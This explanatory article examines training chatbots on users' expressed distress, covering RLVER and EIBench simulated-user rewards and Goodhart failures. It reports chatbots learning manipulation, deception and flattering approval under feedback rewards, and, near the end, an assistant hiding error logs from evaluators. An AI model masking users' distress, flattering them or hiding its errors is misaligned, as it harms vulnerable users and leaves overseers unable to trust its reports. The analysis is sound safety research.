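# AI systems rewarded for lowering expressed distress rather than its causes

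## What it means to target expressed distress

People tell chatbots about grief, money, loneliness and panic, and the companies that run the chatbots can record signs of how those people feel afterwards, such as the rating they leave, the tone of their last messages and whether they come back. A developer can use these records to train an AI system or to choose which of two versions to release. Either way, the developer treats a system as better when its users show less distress. Whether those users also suffer less depends on how they came to show less distress.

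Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot at one in the morning. She owes $9,000 on two credit cards, a letter from a debt collector came that day, and she is panicking. Twenty minutes later she types "I'm fine now, thanks" and closes the window. People do bring such problems to AI. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined a random sample of 1 million conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Of those, 11% concerned personal finance, and credit card debt was among the high-stakes questions. Some users said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

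Her last message could have come about in at least five ways:

- The chatbot helped her write to the card company to ask for a hardship plan, and she sent the letter. Something about the debt has changed.
- The debt is the same, but she worked out that she could clear it in about four years, and she no longer thinks it will ruin her.
- The chatbot told her that everything would be all right. She believed it until she woke up.
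- She began to feel embarrassed, or the replies kept urging her to calm down, so she hid the panic and thanked the chatbot out of politeness.
- After the fourth paragraph of general advice about budgeting she gave up, and "I'm fine now, thanks" was the quickest way out.

Anyone who grades the conversation by its last line will give all five the same mark.

### Felt distress, expressed distress and masking

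Felt distress is the unpleasant experience itself, whether or not anyone can see it. Expressed distress is the part that shows in words, ratings, face, voice or behavior, and it is the only part anyone can score. The causes of distress are the circumstances, bodily conditions and habits of mind that produce the feeling. In this case they include the $9,000, and perhaps also a month of bad sleep or a habit of reading every official letter as a catastrophe. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing someone cares about. A developer who wants users to suffer less and rewards a system when they sound less upset is using expressed distress as a proxy for felt distress.

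Masking is any reduction in expressed distress that leaves felt distress unchanged, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A woman panicking about her debt masks her panic if she hides it, or if she gives up and leaves, because she still feels the panic but no longer shows it. If she comes to see the debt differently and feels better, she has not masked anything, even though she still owes the money.

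Reassurance is harder to classify because it can lower felt distress as well as expressed distress. Suppose it calms a user at 1:20 a.m. A score taken then is accurate, but it is out of date if her distress has returned by breakfast. Rewarding lower expressed distress can therefore go wrong even when everyone is candid, because someone measured too early or because the feeling lifted while its cause remained.

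### Where a person can intervene in an emotion

Psychologists commonly sort these cases using James Gross's process model of emotion regulation. In this model, a person is in a situation, attends to some part of it, appraises what that part means, and responds. In *Emotion regulation*, a review of his own research, Gross identifies five points at which people can intervene. Two concern the situation, which people can choose or change once they are in it, and the other three are attention, appraisal, and response.

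The woman with the debt could use any of the five. She could leave the collector's letter unopened (selecting the situation), negotiate a lower interest rate (modifying the situation), or put on a film and think about something else (redirecting her attention). She could tell herself that the letter is a demand for money and not a court judgment. This is reappraisal, which means changing how one interprets a situation so that it provokes a different emotion. Or she could change her response, either by taking a drug to slow a racing heart or through expressive suppression, which means deliberately holding back the outward signs of an emotion one is having.

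Gross calls the first four points "antecedent-focused", because the person acts before the emotional response is fully under way, and the last "response-focused". This difference in timing implies that reappraisal should lower both the feeling and its display, whereas suppression should lower the display but leave an unpleasant feeling roughly unchanged. Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, tested this on 120 undergraduates who watched a film, about a minute long, of an arm amputation. Students who tried to think about the film with detachment and students who tried to let nothing show both displayed less disgust than students who simply watched, but only the detached group reported feeling less of it. An observer who scored their faces would have concluded that both groups felt better. The experiment concerned disgust at a short film, not dread over years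 of debt, but it shows that a simple instruction can reduce the display of an emotion without reducing the feeling.

The model does not rank the strategies from bad to good, and early strategies are not necessarily healthy. Gross gives the example of a shy person who avoids company, an early intervention that brings short-term relief but leads to isolation. Similarly, leaving the letter unopened may spare the woman an evening of panic while the interest accumulates.

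### How distress gets into a reward

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes a reply by choosing one likely fragment of text after another. Billions of adjustable numbers inside the model determine which fragments are likely. In reward training, the model replies to many prompts, and some procedure gives each reply or whole conversation a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable and replies like the low-scoring ones less so. Developers repeat this cycle many times.

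The reward can come from a person who rates the reply. More often it comes from a second model, which developers have either fitted to people's past ratings or given written standards to grade by. Anthropic describes using written standards to make Claude less flattering about users' relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's principles. A developer could use the same method but grade the user's mood instead of adherence to principles. Researchers have already trained models on emotion scores reported by a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in conversation.

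This procedure can produce masking even if nobody intends it. Suppose users who mention panic a second time are more likely to say thanks and leave after a cool reply with a helpline number than after a question about the collector's letter. If the reward is based on the tone of the user's last message, training makes the cool reply more common. The algorithm adjusts only the chatbot, but the chatbot's replies then shape how users behave.

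Several ordinary signals can carry distress into a reward:

- Thumbs up or down. Claude's users see both buttons under every response. A relieved user may press the first, and so may a flattered one.
- Ratings at the end of a chat, such as "How do you feel now?" on a scale of one to five. People who left in frustration are the least likely to answer.
- Text sentiment, meaning a program's estimate of how positive or negative the user's own messages are. It needs no cooperation from the user.
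- Symptom questionnaires, which ask about days or weeks rather than the last few minutes. One example is the DASS-21, a 21-item scale of depression, anxiety and stress. The answers are still self-reports.
- Return visits. These are ambiguous in both directions: a user may come back because the last talk helped or because its effect wore off, and may stay away because she is well or because she has given up.

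Text sentiment is the closest of these to a pure score of expressed distress. Anthropic measured it in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which selected 131,484 conversations in which people brought emotional or personal needs from an initial set of about 4.5 million. For conversations with at least six user messages, the researchers rated sentiment on a five-step scale from "very negative" (−1) to "very positive" (+1) and compared the user's first three messages with the last three. Coaching, counseling, companionship and personal advice conversations all ended slightly more positive than they began.

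The researchers wrote that their analysis covered only expressed language in single conversations, "not emotional states", and that they could not say whether the shift lasted. They also noted that people tend to describe a problem in their opening messages and discuss it in more neutral terms later, so sentiment can rise over a conversation without anyone feeling different. In a sixth possible history of the debt conversation, then, the woman simply moved on from describing her panic to asking about interest rates.

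### Goodhart's law

Anthropic used its sentiment score to study conversations. Using the same score as a reward is different, because training a model against it can make it a less reliable measure. This risk is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

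When nobody is trying to change how users sound, a user who sounds calmer is often calmer, since feeling better is a common reason for sounding better. Tone is therefore some evidence of how the user feels. Once training rewards a calm tone, it favors any reply that produces a calm last message, including replies that discourage users from complaining. A smaller share of the high-scoring conversations then involve users who feel calm, so tone becomes weaker evidence of how users feel.

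Strathern's version is more absolute than the evidence for most measures supports, which is why "tends to" matters in the definition above. A measure loses more of its value when people can easily change it without changing what it is meant to track. Typing "I'm fine" takes a user almost no effort, far less than paying off a $9,000 debt or learning to see it differently. But a chatbot that really helps may also be the one users thank most reliably, in which case training on the score would make the chatbot more helpful for quite some time.

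### How many people use AI for emotional support

Targeting expressed distress would already affect many people, though estimates of how many vary with the question asked. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. That share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

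Other surveys report higher figures, partly because their questions are broader. A poll by the health research organization KFF found that 16% of US adults had turned to AI for their mental health in the past year. WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*, which reports the poll, attributes the lack of firm estimates largely to the absence of a clear definition of psychological support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, uses the broadest definition. It counts 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but a person could qualify by using a chatbot for amusement.

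Young people and people in distress are more likely to use chatbots for mental health support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 8.2 million young people seek mental health advice from chatbots. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that the share rose from around 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November. Among adults who already use generative AI, almost half of those with severe psychological distress use it for mental health support, compared with nearly a third of users overall (Gawel, 2026, *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*).

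Many of these users tell a chatbot things they keep from other people. Of the young people in the RAND study who sought such advice, 63% had told nobody they did. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey wrote about telling the chatbot how bad their depression really was, and added, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." If a reward made the chatbot less receptive to such candor, people like this respondent would lose one of the few places where they show their distress.

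People disagree about whether talking to AI helps with distress. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 51% of companion users agreed that it makes them feel better when they are stressed or upset. The general public is more doubtful. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots mostly hurt people who use them for depression, 17% think they mostly help, and a third are unsure. Neither figure measures outcomes, and the figure for companion users relies on their reports of how they feel, which is the kind of evidence in dispute.

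### Four views of the target

One view is that developers should optimize what people report, because people know their own feelings better than any outside judge and no better evidence is available at scale. A second view is that training on the distress score will produce masking wherever distress is easier to mask than to relieve. A small numerical model can make this claim precise. A third view is that showing less distress can itself be good for people, so a drop in expressed distress is not a loss even when the feeling takes longer to fade. A fourth view is that developers should target the causes of distress and long-term well-being, and treat what users express as a clue to both.

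These views differ partly over values, such as how much weight a person's own judgment deserves, but much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether hiding a feeling or pushing it away leaves it intact, how much of what people feel anyone can read from their words, faces and voices, and whether venting and reassurance bring lasting relief. They also disagree about whether people learn to mask distress when showing it has bad consequences for them, and whether patients fared better or worse when hospitals were scored on pain. Other disputed questions are what AI systems learn when developers reward them for users' approval or mood, whether people who confide in a comforting chatbot are better off weeks later, and whether anyone can design feedback that masking does not easily satisfy.

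## The case for optimizing what people report

In 1968 the American nurse Margo McCaffery defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is", present whenever that person says so. *The Landscape of Chronic Pain* quotes her and explains that nobody else can observe the experience, so nobody else can prove or disprove it. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) has taken a similar position. Under an older note to its definition, reproduced in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, clinicians should accept reported pain as pain even when they find no damaged tissue. *Don’t tell me, show me* reports that the 2020 revision includes a note that a person's report of pain "should be respected".

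The first view of the target applies this principle about pain to distress. If the woman with the $9,000 debt types that she is panicking, no outsider can correct her. If she says the conversation helped, a developer needs better evidence than her word to mark it as a failure, and developers rarely have that evidence across millions of conversations.

### How outsiders judge pain

The principle matters more because observers do not judge pain well. *Comparison of different pain scoring systems in critically ill patients* describes 75 intensive care patients who could rate their own pain and whose nurses also rated it. A third of the patients gave scores of 4 or more, but only 18% of the nurses did. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, Alotaibi, Aljahany and colleagues found that emergency physicians also tend to underestimate pain, which they link to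 under-treatment.

Some patients have more trouble being believed than others. Clinicians are more likely to see women's pain than men's as exaggerated or psychosomatic, according to *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, although one study in that review found that clinicians believed women's reports of greater pain. *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care in the Context of Pain* describes a study of 981 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain. Men and women had comparable pain scores, but 67% of the men received adequate pain medication, compared with 60% of the women.

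In a study of knee X-rays, patients' reports improved on expert judgment. Radiologists grade arthritis by visible features such as the severity of joint damage. Researchers instead trained an image-recognition network to predict, from the X-ray alone, how much pain the patient had reported. They used 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. *Assessing Pain Research* recounts that the network predicted reported pain 61% better than the traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain. The X-rays therefore showed signs of some of the pain that the standard grades left unexplained.

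In all of these cases, people said they were in pain and were doubted or neglected. The cases are much weaker evidence that people who say they are fine really are. One participant in *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* admitted to under-reporting pain, partly from a sense that the doctor knew better and partly from fear that "they won't believe me". A low pain score from that patient would reflect expectations of doctors as much as pain.

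A defender of self-reports can grant that people sometimes give guarded answers. The solution is to make candor safer, since letting someone else answer for them would only repeat an old mistake. The view assumes only that sufferers are usually better placed than observers to judge what they feel, even if observers can know something about it too. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* disputes the doctrine that pain is inaccessible to others, which it traces largely to Henry Beecher's early use of self-reported pain scores in research, and observes that people in hospitals seem desperate to share their pain.

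### Targets that users cannot report

Defenders of self-report fear paternalism. If a developer aims at something deeper than what users say, such as their real needs, somebody has to decide what those needs are, and a user's objection that the system has got them wrong becomes another symptom to interpret.

*Echo-N1* (2025), a project to train empathetic chatbots, argues that people's stated preferences often differ from what they need at a given moment, so rewards based only on conscious self-assessment mislead the training. Its system infers a profile of the user from recent messages, and a trained judge model scores whether each reply suits that profile. This is a fair point, since someone who generally likes blunt advice may not want it on the night of a bereavement. But under this system, the user's own account of what she wants no longer determines the score.

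Patients in psychotherapy for depression do not appear to routinely exaggerate how much it helped them, which weakens one reason for distrusting self-reports. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of measure in 91 randomized trials with 7,250 participants. Therapy beat the control condition by 0.75 standard deviations on patients' own reports and by 0.87 on clinicians' ratings, even though patients knew whether they had received therapy and gratitude or hope could have inflated their answers. The difference between the two measures stayed about the same when the clinicians did not know who had received therapy. Miguel and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and the difference is smaller than the 0.24 they treat as clinically relevant. The therapists in these trials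 were also not being trained to produce better answers, as an AI system rewarded for lowering reported distress would be.

### What happens when therapists see the scores

Some therapists already use what patients report to guide treatment. *The impact of measurement based care at scale* describes measurement-based care, in which clinicians collect standard questionnaires throughout treatment, share the results with the patient and adapt the treatment accordingly. More advanced systems compare each patient's scores with earlier patients' progress and warn the therapist when someone is "not on track".

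Therapists need progress feedback to warn them when patients may be getting worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians tried to predict which of 550 patients would deteriorate. They named 3, but 40 deteriorated.

In an early analysis of three studies, the psychologist Michael Lambert and colleagues found that feedback had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations among patients who were not on track. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* reports that, in a later analysis of five studies, feedback cut the share of patients who deteriorated from 20% to 12% and raised the share who improved from 22% to 45%. The estimates shrank as trials accumulated. The largest meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review covers 58 studies and 21,699 patients and puts the overall effect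 on symptoms at 0.15. This means the average patient whose therapist received feedback does better than about 56% of patients whose therapists did not, where 50% would mean no effect. For patients not on track, the same analysis found an effect of 0.17, and effects reached 0.35 to 0.49 when the system also gave therapists tools for identifying what had gone wrong.

Listening to patients' ratings helps modestly and at low cost, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the trials measured success with the same questionnaire they used for feedback, which may have taught patients what answer to give. In some groups with severe disorders, feedback had no effect or possibly did harm.

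The analogy with AI training is also imperfect because a therapist who sees a bad score learns that a patient is struggling and decides what to do, whereas a training algorithm uses the score to make some replies more common than others. A reward is much closer to a performance evaluation than to a warning for a therapist, and De Jong and colleagues list using feedback data in performance evaluation as a potential misuse. Scoring American hospitals on their patients' pain is a separate case, and it went less well.

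### RLVER and the simulated user's emotion score

No company can ask a real person for a careful rating after each of the many thousands of replies that training requires. Builders have therefore turned to simulated users. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, developed one at the Chinese technology company Tencent to test chatbots, under the name SAGE. Largely the same team then used it for training, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, describe. One conversation runs as follows:

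1. A language model receives a character to play. The character has a persona (age, job, way of speaking), an upsetting event in the background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen attentively to an emotional outpouring.
2. The chatbot in training replies to the character's opening message.
3. The simulator works out how this character would feel about the reply, writes down the character's inner thoughts and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.
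4. Only then does the simulator write what the character says next.
5. The exchange continues up to a limit on turns, or ends early if the score falls to zero.
6. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward. A conversation that ends at 72 earns 0.72.

Wang and colleagues used this loop to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios. Its score on SAGE's test of 100 other scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to those of the best commercial models of mid-2025. The share of conversations that failed, meaning they ended with a score below 10, fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

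The team varied the characters and gave them eight different wishes so that the chatbot could not learn one way to please everyone. In 58 of the training scenarios the character wants advice that would really help, and in 66 a critical analysis of the problem. In another 66 the character wants to hear that they were not at fault, and in 57 sincere praise. A chatbot that comforts everyone alike therefore scores lower. But in about a quarter of the scenarios, the surest way to a high score is to give the character approval, whether or not they deserve it.

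Each wish stays fixed for the whole conversation, but real people's wishes may change. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a user may need reassurance first, then understanding, and eventually guidance, so the reward's priorities should shift too.

### EIBench and a reward for every reply

A reward based on the final score cannot show which reply did the good. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, a project from Nanjing University and the Chinese company Alibaba, address this with 2,222 scenarios and two running scores for the simulated user. One measures negative emotion (a) and the other the relationship with the chatbot (t), meaning roughly trust and willingness to engage. Both run from 0 to 100. After each reply the simulator writes a short reflection, changes both scores and continues the conversation. The reward for that turn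 is

r = ½ × (−Δa / 100) + ½ × (Δt / 100)

where Δ stands for the change since the previous turn. Suppose a reply takes negative emotion from 80 to 60 and the relationship from 40 to 50. The first half of the formula gives ½ × 0.20 = 0.10, the second gives ½ × 0.10 = 0.05, and the turn earns 0.15. In practice such a jump would take several replies, because the simulator's instructions limit most changes to 8 points a turn, precisely so that one kind sentence cannot undo a crisis. *MICA* (2026) uses a related scheme, which treats the user's unmet needs as a distance and rewards each reply that shortens it.

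The per-turn rewards only divide credit among the replies within a conversation. The overall score depends on where the user ends up relative to three reference points: the starting state, a clear failure and a success. Zhu and colleagues set the success point at a plausible good outcome for each scenario, well short of perfect calm. If success in the scenario above is a negative emotion of 30 and a relationship of 70, then ending at 60 and 50 is 40% of the way there on emotion and a third of the way on the relationship, which averages to about 0.37. Improvement beyond the success point adds nothing to the overall score, so a chatbot trained this way gains nothing there by pushing a grieving user all the way to cheerfulness. This removes one of the more obvious incentives to induce masking.

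Training raised the average test score of Qwen3-8B, another small model, from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended as they began. Training without the per-turn rewards raised it only to −4.9.

The team then checked whether the gain depended on the simulator that had supplied the rewards. Under a second simulator from a different developer, the trained model still scored +16.6, up from −23.7. The drop from one simulator to the other was larger in scenes about comfort than in those about repairing a mistake or holding a boundary. On SAGE, the model's score rose from 16.3 to 28.7, a real gain but far below the 79.2 that Wang and colleagues reached with RLVER by training on SAGE's own simulator. This contrast only weakly suggests that some of RLVER's rise came from fitting the simulator that scored it, because the two projects started from different models.

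In 4,416 comparisons, human annotators played the simulated users' roles, talked to two anonymous chatbots side by side and chose the one that had handled the situation better. Their ranking of 15 chatbots correlated with the main simulator's at 0.82 and with the second simulator's at 0.70. All 15 were existing models, and they did not include the two that Zhu and colleagues had trained on the reward. The comparison therefore supports the score as a measure of ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't show whether the score remains a good measure of chatbots trained to raise it. Goodhart's law describes this risk, and problems of that kind have appeared in other training runs.

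### What a simulated report is worth

These systems handle masking better than a score based on the user's last message would. In RLVER, the simulator sets the character's feelings before writing the character's reply, so a character can thank the chatbot while the score stays at 20. A user who gives up in disgust lowers the score toward zero instead of being counted as calm. EIBench ties its scale more closely to behavior, but it counts a refusal to reply as a sign of extreme distress. If the simulator is accurate, a chatbot can't raise its score by teaching users to hide their panic.

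That accuracy rests on a model's guess about how a person would feel, which fits poorly with the principle that the sufferer knows best. The evidence that the guesses are good is weak. Zhang and colleagues report that SAGE's scores correlate at 0.82 with a standard questionnaire on the quality of a helping relationship, but the same language model played the user and filled in the questionnaire. Four human annotators agreed with SAGE 85.3% of the time about whether a character's mood should rise or fall, and with one another 78.5% of the time. But like the nurses in intensive care, the annotators were observers rather than sufferers, and the person they read about was invented.

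The emotion score is also narrower than its name suggests. RLVER's instructions define it as whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the current conversation. A simulated woman with a $9,000 debt could finish with a score of 95 because the chatbot was good company, even though she still owes the money. The simulation ends with the conversation, so the score doesn't measure whether her comfort lasts.

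Wang and colleagues found that such a score can reward bland comfort. Models they trained without a step of written reasoning before each reply tended to settle on "safe, generic replies" such as "I'm here for you". Their score rose from 13.3 to 61.7, while the version with reasoning reached 79.2 under the same training algorithm, so bland comfort was not the best strategy but still brought a large gain. It could work because characters in the standard simulator could respond well to general encouragement even when the chatbot had not met their goal. However, a language model that graded the chatbots separately gave the version without reasoning the highest marks for practical suggestions. Even so, praise and empathy became much more frequent over the course of training, while advice stayed rare.

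An obvious fix is to train with a character who is harder to please. The team built one that hid its goal and warmed only to replies that addressed that goal. Training with this character produced worse models, even when they were tested with the same character, perhaps because a weak chatbot rarely earned any reward to learn from. On the standard test, the reasoning version of the model trained this way scored 66.4 and the other version scored 19.8.

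In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) try a different correction, rewarding a system both for the simulated user's mood after each reply and for completing the user's task. They report gains in both. The method suits requests that a program can check against a database. For someone with credit card debt, the nearest equivalent would be a record that the card company had agreed to a hardship plan, which a chatbot's developer does not normally see.

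## The case that the score will be met by masking

A developer who never learns whether the card company agreed to a hardship plan can still see how the woman with the $9,000 debt sounds when she leaves. According to the second view of the target, training on how users sound will mostly change how they sound. The argument has three premises:

- Expressed distress and felt distress can come apart, as they did for Gross's students who kept a straight face through the amputation film.
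- Changing what people express is often cheaper than changing what makes them suffer.
- Reward training makes high-scoring replies more common, whatever the reason they scored well.

Masking distress is easier than relieving it because less has to go right. The chatbot can relieve the woman's distress through its cause only if it finds out about the debt, gets the arithmetic right and persuades her to write to the card company, and the company then agrees. It may get a calm last message just by sounding slightly bored by her panic. A model in training produces many variations on its replies, and the easy successes turn up sooner and more often than the hard ones, so the algorithm has more chances to reinforce them.

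Masking can happen without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated approval and traced the manipulation they observed to imperfect feedback.

### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

The worry predates chatbots. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines smarter than people a basic motive of love for all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so that these machines would be "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy." Rewarding a system based on the sentiment of a user's messages is a modest version of the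 same design.

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, saw some of the dangers. He warned against using a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also wanted machines to value predictions of people's future happiness, health and wealth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, used the proposal as an example of failure in a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He asked whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario contradictory because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

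In an email that June, Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. A machine could register every difference between a smiley and a face and still count both as smiles, because no training example had shown whether a smiley counts. Hibbard replied three days later that humans broadly agree on such classifications, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus. By then he had given up the idea of fixing in advance how machines recognize happiness. He wanted them to keep relearning it from people, but still wanted long-term human happiness to be the basic reward.

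Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* adds an objection that applies even if the machine has learned exactly what people count as a smile. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was strong enough, it could wire their faces into permanent smiles. This objection matters more for distress, because a program can correctly classify "I'm fine now, thanks" as calm when the woman who typed it may still be panicking. Hibbard's appeal to consensus doesn't help, since everyone agrees that the sentence is calm, but his appeal to long-term happiness does if someone can measure it.

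The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the example famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called it "perverse instantiation", meaning that an AI does what people asked for in a way they did not foresee and would not want. IEET, a technology ethics institute, recounts that an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyze their facial muscles into beaming smiles. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, mentions a second route, through people's neurochemicals. Paralysis is the purest form of masking because it changes only the expression, whereas a drug could change the feeling too and still leave every cause of distress in place.

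A chatbot doesn't need the enormous power of the machines in these stories to produce masking, since people routinely discourage one another from complaining with a few words. Hibbard later stressed that harm can arise without malice. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines a company that instructs a very capable AI to maximize profits. The AI may encourage people to become addicted to it, although the chief executive did not intend this.

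### The argument in numbers

A small model shows how much masking to expect. Imagine that a chatbot could send many different replies to the same message, and that each would lower the user's expressed distress by some number of points. That drop has two parts:

observed drop = real relief + masking

Replies differ in how much of each they produce. Suppose relief varies across replies with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 point, and masking, being easier to change, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that the two vary independently, so that knowing how much a reply relieves someone says nothing about how much it masks. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. Relief therefore contributes 1 to the variance of the observed drop, masking contributes 4, and relief's share is

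1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

If both quantities follow a bell curve, this share also gives the best guess about any reply that the developer selects for its large drop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers train language models hard against an imperfect reward, states the general formula. In the terms used here, it is

expected relief = average relief + 0.2 × (observed drop − average drop)

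If a reply lowers expressed distress by 5 points more than the average reply does, about 1 of those 5 extra points therefore comes from relief and 4 come from masking. The one-fifth share for relief applies only to the reply's advantage over the average. If every reply brought at least some relief, the selected one would too.

Selecting on the score still helps users in this model. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 replies yields, on average, an observed drop 5.6 points larger than usual and 1.1 points of extra relief. A developer who could see relief directly and picked the best of 100 replies would gain 2.5 points. Using the proxy therefore loses more than half of the possible benefit and makes the improvement look about five times as large as it is.

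That changes if replies that mask more distress tend to relieve less of it. This is plausible because a question about the collector's letter keeps the woman upset for longer but may lead to a solution, while a reply that ends the conversation prevents both. If the two standard deviations stay the same and the correlation between relief and masking is −0.75, each additional point of observed drop comes with a quarter of a point less relief on average. At any correlation below −0.5, a better score means a worse outcome on average.

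In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often very large gaps between goal and measure arise. The strong form is more likely when the distribution of gaps has a long tail, meaning that extreme gaps are not especially rare. For distress, a long tail would mean that a few replies silence users almost completely, and a developer who searched hard enough for the best score would find those replies.

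### Two replies to the same message

In the model, relief happens during the conversation, but much of it may come later. Suppose the woman arrives with her distress at 8 out of 10, and the chatbot can answer in two ways.

The chatbot can ask what the letter demands and what she can afford each month. She has to look at figures she has been avoiding, so her expressed distress stays at 8 tonight. Over the following days she sends the letter to the card company, and a week later her felt distress is 5. Alternatively, the chatbot can soothe her by saying that these things usually work out and that she should get some sleep. Her expressed distress falls to 4 tonight, but a week later, with the debt unchanged and the collector calling, her felt distress is 8.

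A reward equal to the drop by the end of the chat gives the opening reply 0 and the soothing reply 4.

Suppose the chatbot soothes users like her one time in ten before training and nine times in ten afterwards. Average expressed distress at the end of a chat falls from 7.6 to 4.4, which the developer will see as a large improvement. But average felt distress a week later, which the developer doesn't track, rises from 5.3 to 7.7.

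The numbers in this example are invented, and they assign all the benefit to one reply. Someone who sleeps well may handle the letter better in the morning, in which case the soothing reply deserves part of its reward. The example proves only that the score can fall while distress rises. Evidence from real replies is needed to show how often lowering the score and lowering distress require different replies.

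### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Optimizing a proxy can go wrong in several ways, which call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four kinds, and rewarding lower expressed distress could produce all four.

The calculation that gave one fifth is an example of what they call regressional failure. Anyone who selects for a measure that equals the goal plus noise also selects for the noise. No choice of measure avoids this entirely, but it is the mildest kind of failure, because the goal still improves on average as the measure does. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this kind of failure. Such noise also does not explain the worst results. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the score that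 stood in for the true goal first rose with the proxy and then fell.

In extremal failure, a measure works over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. In ordinary conversations, users who end on a calm note may usually feel better, but the calmest endings could come disproportionately from people who have stopped confiding.

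Causal failure occurs when someone changes a measure without advancing the goal it is meant to track. A teacher who inflates her pupils' grades hasn't taught them anything. Similarly, a chatbot that urges a user to end on a positive note raises the sentiment score without relieving the user's distress.

The last kind, adversarial failure, involves another agent whose behavior responds to the measure. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the person under the incentive finds some cause of the measure that had been constant or unnoticed and starts to change it. A chatbot's receptiveness to complaints could be such a cause. If chatbots had always been about equally receptive, nobody studying old conversations would have noticed the effect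 on users' tone, and training could then change how receptive they are. Unlike the cobra breeders, a language model would not have to know what it was doing.

### Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In the example of the two replies, the reward went wrong because it came before the outcome. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes a general version of this problem, in which an AI system learns from the judgments of people who see only part of what it did.

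Their main example is a software assistant that has to install two programs. A human evaluator compares logs of its work. When an installation fails, the log normally shows an error, but the assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log has no message about the second program, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. An evaluator who is not suspicious enough will prefer the clean log to one with an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors. In simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to installing the program openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

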